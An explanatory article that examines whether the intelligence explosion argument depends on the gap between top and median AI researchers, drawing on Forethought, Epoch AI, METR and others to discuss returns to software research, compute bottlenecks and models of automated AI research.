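# Researcher quality and the intelligence explosion: how much the argument depends on the gap between the best and the rest

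## What is the intelligence explosion argument, and where does researcher quality enter it?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that each round of improvement makes the next round faster. The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965, when he argued that a machine that outdid any person at all intellectual work could also design better machines, which would then design even better ones. Good's argument was theoretical, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now plan for this process. They build the most capable ("frontier") AI models and already use them throughout their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target date for an automated AI researcher.

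Human researchers differ in how much they achieve, and AI companies pay them as though they differ enormously. If an AI system takes over a researcher's job, it presumably matters which researcher it replaces and how well it does the work. Good's version of the argument doesn't specify either.

### The loop

The modern form of the argument starts with a company that trains an AI system able to do everything its human researchers do at a computer. The company runs many copies of the system to develop better software. "Software" here covers nearly everything in an AI system except the chips, including the network's design, the training method, the data, and the tools attached to the finished model. When the copies find an improvement, the company can use the chips it already owns to run more copies or train a better system. The research workforce is then larger or better, so the next improvement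 comes sooner.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, calls this a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and so accelerate AI progress while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. The paper holds chips fixed because sceptics usually object that nobody can design and manufacture hardware fast enough. If software alone can sustain the loop, that objection is much weaker.

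According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, probably fewer than 10,000 people work on frontier AI research. But if models could match a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could do the work of millions of such engineers.

However, researchers pick the easy ideas first, so each further gain in software takes more work than the last. If ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce improves, the loop slows down. According to 80,000 Hours, the outcome depends on whether algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays constant. Economists write this condition as r > 1, where r is the returns to software research.

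Effective compute, a measure that recurs in the debate, is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips. Forethought cites an estimate that training efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

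The other measure is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI doing research than it would with humans alone. At a multiplier of 3, one year brings three years' worth of progress. 80,000 Hours reports that in March 2025 Tom Davidson of Forethought thought three years of progress in one was the most likely result, and that ten years in one was possible. The number of AI copies that a given stock of chips can run has recently more than tripled each year, so three years of progress would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million.

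The closest thing to a measured multiplier comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. Its central estimate is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This is at best a rough proxy for the multiplier, since benchmark scores reflect training compute as well as software, and Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025. Outsiders also cannot check much of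 the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

Besides the 1.9 figure, the same investigation reports a productivity estimate from Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model. In informal polls and interviews, they said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Self-reports are weak evidence, but even a much smaller true figure would leave a gap between how much faster people feel they work and how much faster the models improve. The way AI companies do research may explain part of that gap.

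### How a frontier company does research

Suppose a researcher thinks a change to the training method will make a model reason better. She writes the code, trains one small model with the change and another without it, and compares the two. If the change seems to help, she tries it at a larger scale, since a change that works on a small model may do nothing for a big one. If it still helps, the company adds it to the main training run for its next model. OpenAI describes its own work similarly and adds that a failure at any step can delay the whole process. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, divides the work into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

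Agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) help with some phases of research far more than others. At OpenAI they write a lot of code and monitor many training runs, but very little of the text they produce is high-level planning.

Every trial in this process uses chips. Experiment compute is the computing power a company can use to test research ideas, and it competes with the main training runs and with serving customers. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within the training workloads it analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in a week. Work on other models absorbed about 85% of the freed computing power, which illustrates how scarce compute is, since researchers already had other uses for it. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for progress and expects it may become more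 important as other bottlenecks ease.

When a company has more ideas than it can test, it needs research taste, the part of researcher quality that involves choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets insights from two of them and a superstar from three. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much, because they find the same two insights again. Some researchers also have a reputation for successful "yolo runs", in which they make many ambitious changes at once on intuition. Anyone who can do this reliably saves a lot of computing power, because others would have to test each change separately.

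AI systems still seem weakest at taste. OpenAI researchers said in November 2026 that agents lack it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Those who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some of them said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, in conversation with the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that the human lead in ideas would last long.

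Researcher quality also seems to include skill in execution, which is separate from taste. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two frontier models 3,000 hours of chip time each to develop a new training technique, then compared the results with a technique from a human-written paper that neither model had seen. The better attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after an adjustment for slower training. Newer models still fell short of the paper's results, even though the paper was probably in their training data. The test used a single paper, so this evidence is only suggestive and the 15% figure deserves little weight.

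In its November 2026 *Research acceleration* update, OpenAI estimated that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, with humans "still central". Anthropic stated in a filing the same month that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this judgement on expected future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on current models.

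### Starting level, slope and ceiling

Researcher quality is how much research progress a person or AI system produces with a given amount of time and computing power. It can enter the loop at three places, and people who argue about its importance often have different places in mind.

One is the starting level, meaning whether the AI that first takes over a company's research is as good as a typical researcher or as good as the best. 80,000 Hours pictures AI rising from the standard of a junior engineer to that of a mid-level engineer and then a top researcher. It also imagines a firm in which every worker is a copy of whoever is best at that role. How much that adds depends on the gap between the best and the rest. If the best researcher gets one and a half times as much from an experiment as the median one, a laboratory of copied stars has a modest advantage over a laboratory of copied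 median staff. If the ratio is a hundred, the advantage is huge. As of November 2026, AI had not reached the top standard. METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints.

The slope is how much faster research goes as the AI improves. A wide gap between median and top researchers means that an AI system gains a lot of research output by crossing it, but the width doesn't determine how quickly the system crosses. If the gap is tenfold and the system crosses it in three doublings of effective compute, each doubling multiplies its research output by about 2.2. If the crossing takes thirty doublings, each one adds only about 8%. Arguing from a wide gap to a steep slope therefore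 also requires an estimate of how much software progress it takes to cross the gap.

Forethought's own calculation mostly leaves out differences in researcher quality. To estimate how hard software progress has been to sustain, it measures effort by the number of human researchers in the field, which treats them as interchangeable. Forethought does say that improvements in what AI systems can do may matter more than improvements in efficiency, but are much harder to quantify.

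Another question is how far an AI researcher could surpass the best human. In Epoch AI's example, the superstar learns something from three experiments out of ten. A perfect judge of the same ten experiments would learn from all of them, a little over three times as much, and after that could only improve by thinking of better experiments. Nobody knows how much improvement that would allow. AI systems would have other advantages over people, such as speed and the ability to share whatever one copy learns, even if no system ever had better taste than the best human. However, a fast researcher with ordinary taste would still have to wait for chips to run its experiments.

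### The question as Epoch AI posed it

In May 2026 Epoch AI connected this debate to researchers' salaries. By its ballpark estimates, superstar researchers at frontier companies earn more than ten times what most of their colleagues do, and perhaps more than a hundred times what an average AI postdoc does. Salaries range from around $50,000 a year to over $30 million, with the top figures taken from news reports. These gaps in pay may not match the gaps in researcher quality.

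That reading conflates three different spreads. The spread of ability is how much better one person is than another at skills such as choosing experiments or getting thousands of chips to work together. The spread of output is how much more one person produces than another, and it can be much wider. If research needs four skills that multiply together, someone who is 50% better at each produces about five times as much. Output also depends on resources, so a researcher with a large team and first claim on the chips may outproduce an equally good colleague who has neither. The spread of pay reflects how much a company will pay to have one person rather than the next best. It can be wider still because of the superstar effect, in which markets turn small differences in ability into large differences in pay. Companies also pay for things that have little to do with quality in the sense used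 here, such as managing a team or knowing the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run.

Epoch AI says that if a hundredfold gap in pay reflects a hundredfold gap in quality, simulating a top researcher might speed up progress much more than simulating an average one. It adds that the gap in quality, and so the extra speed, may be far smaller if the superstar effect explains much of the pay gap. The hundredfold figure compares stars with postdocs, however, and the median-to-top gap (the ratio of the best researchers' quality to the median researcher's in a stated group) depends on the group. Among the staff of a frontier company, even the pay gap is closer to tenfold.

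In a footnote, Epoch AI doubts that any of this is "very load-bearing" for people who believe in the intelligence explosion. It gives no argument, and even if it is right about what believers rely on, the gap could still matter. Someone could accept the loop because there would be millions of competent copies where there are now thousands of people, and still find that the size of the gap greatly changes the expected speed. Those who think quality matters greatly can point to the ten experiments, where extra researchers add little and a better one adds a third insight. But the same scarcity of chips also supports a more sceptical view, that experiment compute sets the pace no matter who or what chooses the experiments. Forethought takes this objection seriously but thinks there are plausible ways around it, since more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need.

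Epoch AI mentions in a second footnote that AI companies may misjudge how much researcher quality matters, which is another possible explanation of the pay gap. Salaries show at most what companies believe. If companies overrate their best researchers, anyone who infers the quality gap from salaries will overestimate it too, and will then expect too much from an AI system that matches those researchers.

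## Would AI research still accelerate if all researchers were equally good?

The clearest argument that an intelligence explosion needs no talent gap is a toy model in a 2025 Forethought paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. In the model, all AI researchers are equally productive and never get better at research. Improving their software only lets the same chips run more of them.

The model starts with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and any number of doublings fits into eight months. In practice, a physical limit would eventually stop this. But if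 the number of papers needed triples each time, from 2 to 6 to 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.

Neither version contains a star researcher. They differ only in how quickly the work gets harder.

### The condition on r

The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If S is software efficiency and E is cumulative research effort, then S grows in proportion to E^r.

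To double S, the researchers must therefore multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last. The workforce also doubles each time, because software that is twice as efficient lets the chips run twice as many copies. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. This factor is less than 1, meaning the doublings get faster, exactly when r is above 1.

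At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress speeds up. At r = 0.8, each takes about 1.19 times as long, so progress slows down.

Suppose every researcher has quality q, so that research accumulates at a rate of q × S. Raising q tenfold cuts the length of every doubling to a tenth. The ratio between the lengths of one doubling and the next stays the same, since q cancels out. The table below assumes that the first doubling takes ordinary researchers 30 days.

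| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.8, everyone ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 30 days | 30 days | 3 days |
| 5th doubling | 19 days | 60 days | 6 days |
| 10th doubling | 11 days | 143 days | 14 days |
| All ten (about 1,000-fold) | 188 days | 738 days | 74 days |

So people who say the argument survives without a talent gap are right about whether progress speeds up by itself. They would be wrong to conclude that quality doesn't matter. In the last column progress slows from the start, yet it reaches a thousandfold improvement in less than half the time that ordinary researchers need at r = 1.2. (This assumes that better researchers can use their full advantage, which they may not be able to do if computing power for experiments is scarce.)

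Researcher quality affects the condition for acceleration only if it rises during the loop. At r = 0.8, each doubling of software takes about 2.38 times as much work as the last, while the number of copies only doubles. If each doubling also made every copy 19% more productive, the workforce would keep up, since 2 × 1.19 is 2.38. If top researchers are ten times as productive as median ones, AI systems would improve at least that quickly by going from median to top in about thirteen doublings or fewer. The gap between human researchers is therefore relevant to r because it is evidence of how much more research AI systems can produce as they improve.

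### How large is r?

The best data come from image recognition. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency in this field doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and compared this with the growth in the number of researchers. Its central estimate of r is 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson consider these less relevant to frontier AI than image recognition.

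All these estimates are shaky, partly because the average researcher may have become better or worse over the period, as Eth and Davidson note. Suppose the number of researchers doubled but weaker newcomers lowered average quality by 10%. Effort then grew only 1.8-fold, and the true r is about 1.65 rather than 1.4. If the newcomers were better than the people already in the field, the true r is below 1.4.

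Eth and Davidson then adjust for factors missing from the data. Companies also improve models after the main training run, and new software makes models more capable as well as cheaper. Each might double r, which suggests a range of about 1 to 4. But researchers had more and more chips during the period, and those chips may have driven many of the discoveries. With the number of chips held fixed, Eth and Davidson's best guess for r falls to between 0.5 and 2.

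Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, does a similar calculation in more detail. Its median for r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and it gives a chance of about 60% that r is above 1 when AI takes over the research. Acceleration at the median would be mild. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the number of copies makes research only about 23% faster, because copies duplicate each other's work and share the same chips. Under that assumption, each doubling at r = 1.2 takes 0.97 times as long as the last, compared with 0.89 times without it.

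The acceleration would also be temporary. They assume that r declines steadily to zero as software approaches its physical limit, which they guess is about eleven tenfold improvements away. On that path, r drops below 1 after about two of those improvements.

### Does r stay above 1 without gains in capability?

Davidson and Houlden count a software improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Making an AI system a better researcher therefore raises their estimate of r, even if the same chips can't run more copies of it. So the figure of 1.2 doesn't describe a world where all researchers are equally good and stay that way.

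Researcher quality can be converted into an equivalent number of researchers. In Davidson's illustration, raising researchers' ability by one standard deviation makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and so does tripling their number. He assumes that each further standard deviation speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5 and is equivalent to another tripling. A genius who speeds up progress tenfold then counts as about 500 average researchers.

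Davidson accepts that this is unrealistic, since perhaps no number of average people could do what the genius does. It is also unrealistic to assume that a laboratory could keep tripling its staff and get the same benefit each time. He hopes the two errors roughly cancel. That seems reasonable for small improvements, but we have little evidence to test it for AI systems far better than any human.

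The conversion doubles the estimate of r, because Davidson and Houlden take each doubling of effective compute to be worth two doublings of copies. They report that experiments with small machine learning models suggest about 1.7, while studies of human productivity suggest 2.5.

Davidson also checked this assumption himself. His median parameters imply that AI systems trained with ten times the effective compute do research 4 times as fast. He then made a second estimate by combining a survey that compared top researchers with median ones and an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of how much effective compute separates a better human expert from a worse one. By this estimate, the systems would do research only 2.2 times as fast. Davidson took the discrepancy as a sign that he may have given too much weight to capability. However, 2.2 may be too low, because Greenblatt assumed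 that some of the extra compute would go towards more copies and faster thinking.

If everything else in the calculation stays the same, r reaches 1 when tenfold effective compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast. Davidson's two figures, 4 and 2.2, fall on either side of that, so the choice between them determines whether r is above or below 1.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that r would be between 1 and 2 without any gains in capability, and they consider it fairly likely that r would still be above 1. But this estimate doesn't include the three downward corrections they make to their main one. In the table, the first column of figures is theirs, and the other two apply the same corrections to Davidson's lower figure and to the estimate without capability gains.

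| Step | Davidson and Houlden | Research 2.2x as fast per tenfold compute | No gains in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition data | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Capability, or conversion to running costs | 2.8 | 1.6 | about 1 |
| Improvements after main training | 4 | 2.3 | 1 to 2 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 | 1.7 | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| Largest available scale stops growing | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
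| Returns worsen by 2030 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.6 |

With the same threefold uncertainty in either direction, the chance that r is above 1 falls from 60% to about a third in the middle column. Acceleration in the toy model is even less likely in the column without capability gains. At r = 0.6, each doubling of software would have to make every copy 59% more productive just to keep progress from slowing.

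All of these figures are uncertain. For example, the correction for the scale of hardware nearly halves r, and it comes from comparing two estimates of progress in image recognition, with doubling times of nine and sixteen months. Without that correction, r stays above 1 in the middle column and perhaps just above 1 in the last. Still, the claim that identical copies are enough looks weaker than it does in the toy model. On Davidson and Houlden's numbers, a self-sustaining acceleration probably requires AI systems to become better researchers as well as more numerous.

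### Thirty copies of every colleague

r only describes what happens after AI takes over the research. There is also an initial jump in speed from having so many more researchers, and this needs no improvement in quality at all.

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each of their colleagues. The copies have the same skills as the original but think 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much intellectual labour. Davidson and Houlden report that the researchers' estimates of the speed-up in AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5.

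The scenario keeps the mix of talent the same, since the company's best and worst researchers each get 30 copies. If the interviewees' answers are even roughly right, a company could make progress several times faster without any AI system that is better than the person it replaces. But a fivefold gain from 900 times the labour is small, at about 18% for each doubling of labour. The interviewees expected limited computing power for experiments to hold the copies back.

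The survey is weak evidence because it asked only five people to imagine something that has never happened, and their answers depended on the question. When they estimated the separate sources of the speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the geometric mean rose to 14. We also can't infer from the survey what a laboratory of median researchers would achieve, because the copies include copies of the best researchers. Davidson and Houlden expect an AI system as good as the best human researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones.

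Allowing for other methods too, they assume that the initial jump makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. A jump of that size makes a fizzle less reassuring. Suppose r starts at 0.7, as in the middle column of the table, and their other median assumptions hold. Progress slows from the first day, but the eightfold speed-up takes about thirteen doublings to wear off. Those doublings take about a year, compared with more than three years at the recent rate, which they put at one doubling every three months. So a laboratory of AI researchers no better than today's staff might still make remarkable progress for a year, followed by slower progress.

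### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether today's AI systems already sustain the loop. They break it into three links:

- how much more efficient software becomes when research effort rises;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when software is more efficient.

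Each link is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, progress accelerates without more people or chips.

The return to research effort plays the same role as r, except that effort here includes experiment compute as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it is about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each tenfold increase in effective compute has come with a gain of about 15 points on the index. On these estimates, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

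For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them 4 times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, which is less than the loop requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the benefit. If Claude only doubled their productivity, the gain was about 4% per point.

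The threshold is uncertain. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still only tripled, the return to research is about 2 and the threshold drops to around 7%, so 9% would be enough. In a July note published by METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. They are least certain about the link from capability to research, the step that depends on researcher quality.

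Cunningham and colleagues think this link is getting stronger, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. There may be little warning if the link becomes strong enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold, which depends on how strong the feedback is relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. In that model, the threshold doesn't correspond to any particular level of capability, and AI development can pass it before anyone notices progress speeding up.

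These calculations are mainly about AI getting better at research, while the toy model relies on running more AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that offers some evidence on the effect of running more. An agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. It found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and its returns fell off much more slowly. Apparently the agent ran out of easy ideas, and more computing power didn't help it find hard ones. The results come from a single run on one task. A better agent might get much further before it stalled, but that gain would come from the agent's quality rather than from running more AI.

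## Can more or faster researchers replace better ones when computing power is scarce?

How much the median-to-top gap matters depends on whether AI research in general works like METR's NanoGPT experiment, in which running more AI eventually stopped helping. If a company can make up for mediocre judgement by running more or faster copies, an AI system that only matches a median researcher is nearly as useful as one that matches the best, and the gap does little to weaken the intelligence explosion argument. If it can't, an intelligence explosion requires better AI researchers, however many ordinary ones are already running.

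Scarce chips make substitution harder, because all the copies have to test their ideas on the same hardware.

### How many ordinary researchers equal a great one?

Doubling a research team rarely doubles what it finds, because people duplicate each other's work and have to keep each other informed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that the burden of communication grows with the square of a team's size. A team of 800 contains about 320,000 pairs of colleagues, and a team of 200,000 contains about 20 billion.

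Economists often express the penalty as an exponent. With an exponent of 0.4, 50 times as many workers have the effect of about 5 times as many, since 50^0.4 is 4.8. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling the copies makes research 23% faster, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.3. The table shows how many times as many researchers a laboratory would need to keep up with a rival whose staff are all better, assuming that doubling everyone's quality doubles the speed of research.

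| Exponent | Speed-up from 50 times the researchers | Extra headcount to match a rival twice as good | Extra headcount to match a rival ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15x | 2.7x | 27x |
| 0.4 | 4.8x | 5.7x | 316x |
| 0.3 | 3.2x | 10x | 2,154x |

Adding researchers can make up for a twofold gap in quality fairly easily. A tenfold gap is hard to make up, even for a company that runs a thousand AI researchers for every person it used to employ. With an exponent of 0.4 on the number of researchers, that workforce would make research 16 times as fast if the AIs were as good as the old staff, but only 1.6 times as fast if they were a tenth as good.

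A constant exponent may also overstate the benefit of adding researchers, because it lets progress rise without limit as a company adds more. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that today's tools limit how much research effort anyone can use at once. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, however many researchers there are. Better tools for dividing and recombining work raise the limit. The usual models still hold if these tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer, or automation only makes steady growth faster. Trammell expects a large one-off gain when AI takes over research, since copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training, but he says almost nobody has studied how quickly the limit rises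 after that.

### Ten experiments and an apple tree

The table assumes that enough ordinary researchers can always match a great one. This isn't true in Epoch AI's example, where a company can run only ten experiments at once. A hundred very good researchers still find only two insights, while a superstar finds three. To find three without the superstar, the company would need to run fifteen experiments at once, which takes 50% more chips.

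Faster thinking does a little better than extra headcount. Suppose a round of experiments takes thirty days on the chips, and researchers need another ten to plan it and interpret the results. A very good researcher who thought infinitely fast would shorten the cycle from forty days to thirty, so insights would come 1.33 times as fast. The superstar, working at ordinary human speed, makes them come 1.5 times as fast. (With a ten-day experiment instead, the fast thinker would win.)

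Epoch AI's example depends heavily on everyone finding the same two insights. If each very good researcher instead learned from two randomly chosen experiments, a pair of them would together learn from 3.6 of the ten on average, which is more than the superstar does. Five would learn from 6.7. Real colleagues' insights presumably overlap less than in Epoch AI's example but more than in this random case.

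Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, put a similar idea into a formula. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while an AI agent can reach only the lowest share, λ. Both find apples at a rate proportional to the number still within reach. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples, then:

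apples left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The part before the plus sign represents the low apples, which both can pick, and the rest represents the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples on a tree, and each $1,000 spent on them finds half of what remains within reach. The first $1,000 picks 30% of the tree, the next 15%, and the next 7.5%. People can reach every apple but find only 10% of the remaining ones per $1,000. With equal spending on each group, people start far behind but overtake the agents before spending reaches $9,000 per group. A company should therefore spend on agents first and then switch to people.

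Epoch AI applies the same reasoning to human researchers of equal quality. In its model, the value of each extra researcher falls exponentially, because the model assumes that researchers search independently and find ideas in proportion to how many are left. Epoch AI calls both assumptions debatable, since researchers can coordinate and don't all think alike.

The limit on reach seems more important than the exponential decline. Cunningham and Shetty show how to fit their model into a standard model of economic growth, in which knowledge rises by the same percentage each time cumulative human effort doubles. In that version, people of equal quality never run out of useful work, although each discovery takes more effort. Agents do run out of useful work, because adding more of them doesn't bring the higher apples within reach. A new generation of agents that reaches higher brings another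 burst of progress. The loop can sustain itself without people only if there are enough apples just above the agents' current reach. Cunningham and Shetty leave experiment compute out of the model, so this limit would apply even to a company with unlimited chips.

Cunningham and Shetty's evidence comes from early 2026. In a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model faster, Muon, a human-invented method for updating the model's weights, cut training time by 21%. Two contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each. On a related task, an agent run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes in two days, found around 20 that worked, and improved training time by about 11%. They loosely estimate that an agent could find improvements worth between a week and a month of professional work, and that running it twice didn't double the gain. Newer AI systems probably have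 a higher ceiling. This evidence doesn't show that median human researchers have a similar ceiling, and the model assumes that they don't.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Greenblatt and Lifland are more optimistic about what a large, fast and excellent workforce could do with limited chips. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three hypothetical companies with the same total computing power, measured in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip.

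| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier company | Like today's frontier companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

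NormalCorp is a frontier company of the near future, and AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI takes over the research. AutomatedCorp's researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so one calendar year gives them 50 years of working time, and their chips seem 50 times slower to them. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore side effects of this set-up, such as AutomatedCorp's apparent ability to run a training job for five years.

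Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. That would make NormalCorp at least 10 times as productive with the same computing power. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp involves the same change in speed and a bigger change in headcount, so he expects at least a similar gain, with a best guess of about 20 times.

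The bigger change in headcount is meant to allow for diminishing returns. Going from 800 workers to 4,000 at an exponent of 0.7 has about the same effect as going from 4,000 to 200,000 at an exponent of 0.3, a little over threefold in each case.

Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would hardly pull ahead has to explain why extra labour stops helping right around the level that human companies happen to have. They imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than humans, with researchers no better than our median. An ordinary human company would look to these aliens the way AutomatedCorp looks to us, and they would be wrong to dismiss its advantage.

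The thought experiment changes speed, numbers and quality at once, so it doesn't show how much quality contributes. The five researchers interviewed for Forethought offer a rough comparison. They expected a fivefold speed-up from 900 times the labour with the mix of talent unchanged. At the same rate of return, AutomatedCorp's 2,500 times the labour would bring a speed-up of about 6.4. Greenblatt's guess is three times that. World-class quality may explain the difference, but he may also be more optimistic about labour in general.

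Greenblatt and Lifland concede an asymmetry between SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp. SlowCorp loses all its best researchers, while its median researcher stays the same. AutomatedCorp raises everyone to the top level, but its best researchers are no better than NormalCorp's. If a few excellent people supply most of the important judgement, losing them would hurt more than adding thousands like them would help. In Epoch AI's example, a company that loses its only superstar drops from three insights to two, while a company that fills its staff with copies of that superstar stays at three. Copies would still help if the superstar had been too busy to look at most experiments.

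They could have made the two steps symmetric by improving every AutomatedCorp researcher by the full median-to-top gap, but that would have put the best ones far above any human, and they wanted to keep the example within the human range. They also think the first automated laboratories will probably have many AI researchers at about the level of the best humans rather than a few far above it.

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objects that companies have adapted their methods to today's ratio of researchers to chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for every researcher, and nobody knows how to use so many. A company that had always worked with this ratio would have automated its searches for good training settings and made its training runs far more parallel. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by less than a SlowCorp that had to start with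 today's methods. Part of the tenfold difference therefore comes from the sudden change in ratio, and that part does not imply any speedup for AutomatedCorp.

Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate a version of this worry, in which AI research is like a farm with a sensible balance of land and water. The farm loses most of its wheat if it has a hundredth of the water, but gains little from a hundred times as much. They doubt that AI research has such a narrow balance. Computing power for research grew more than ten-million-fold between AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network of 2012, and 2025, and companies kept finding uses for it. Companies also can't buy much faster or much better employees at any price, so they didn't choose today's level of talent as the best one. The commenter points out that the growth in computing power took years, which gave researchers time to adapt. That seems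 right, and it makes the tenfold estimate look too high as a guide to AutomatedCorp. But the commenter accepts that AutomatedCorp would have plenty of working time to change its methods.

Other commenters doubt the value of the extra labour itself. One expects a thousand research groups to find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and considers a 10-fold speed-up more likely than a 20-fold one. Someone replies that even with an exponent of 0.4, about the harshest they have heard of, AutomatedCorp's extra workers would still provide a fivefold benefit on top of their 50-fold speed. Another commenter thinks speed mainly gives researchers more time to think between experiments, and tentatively expects the returns to that extra time to diminish sharply.

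### Are chips and researchers substitutes?

The objection closest to the empirical research is that the quantity to hold fixed may be the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, not its total computing power. That number may not have grown since 2012, because the largest models grew too. In the discussion of SlowCorp, a supporter of this view doubts that any number of experiments on GPT-2-sized models could have produced today's reasoning models, since such small models may be too weak to show whether the idea works. One reply is that a company with many AI researchers could aim for a smaller model and test its ideas close to that scale. On this view, the smaller model would use perhaps a thousandth of the training compute, which is equivalent to losing a little over four years of algorithmic progress.

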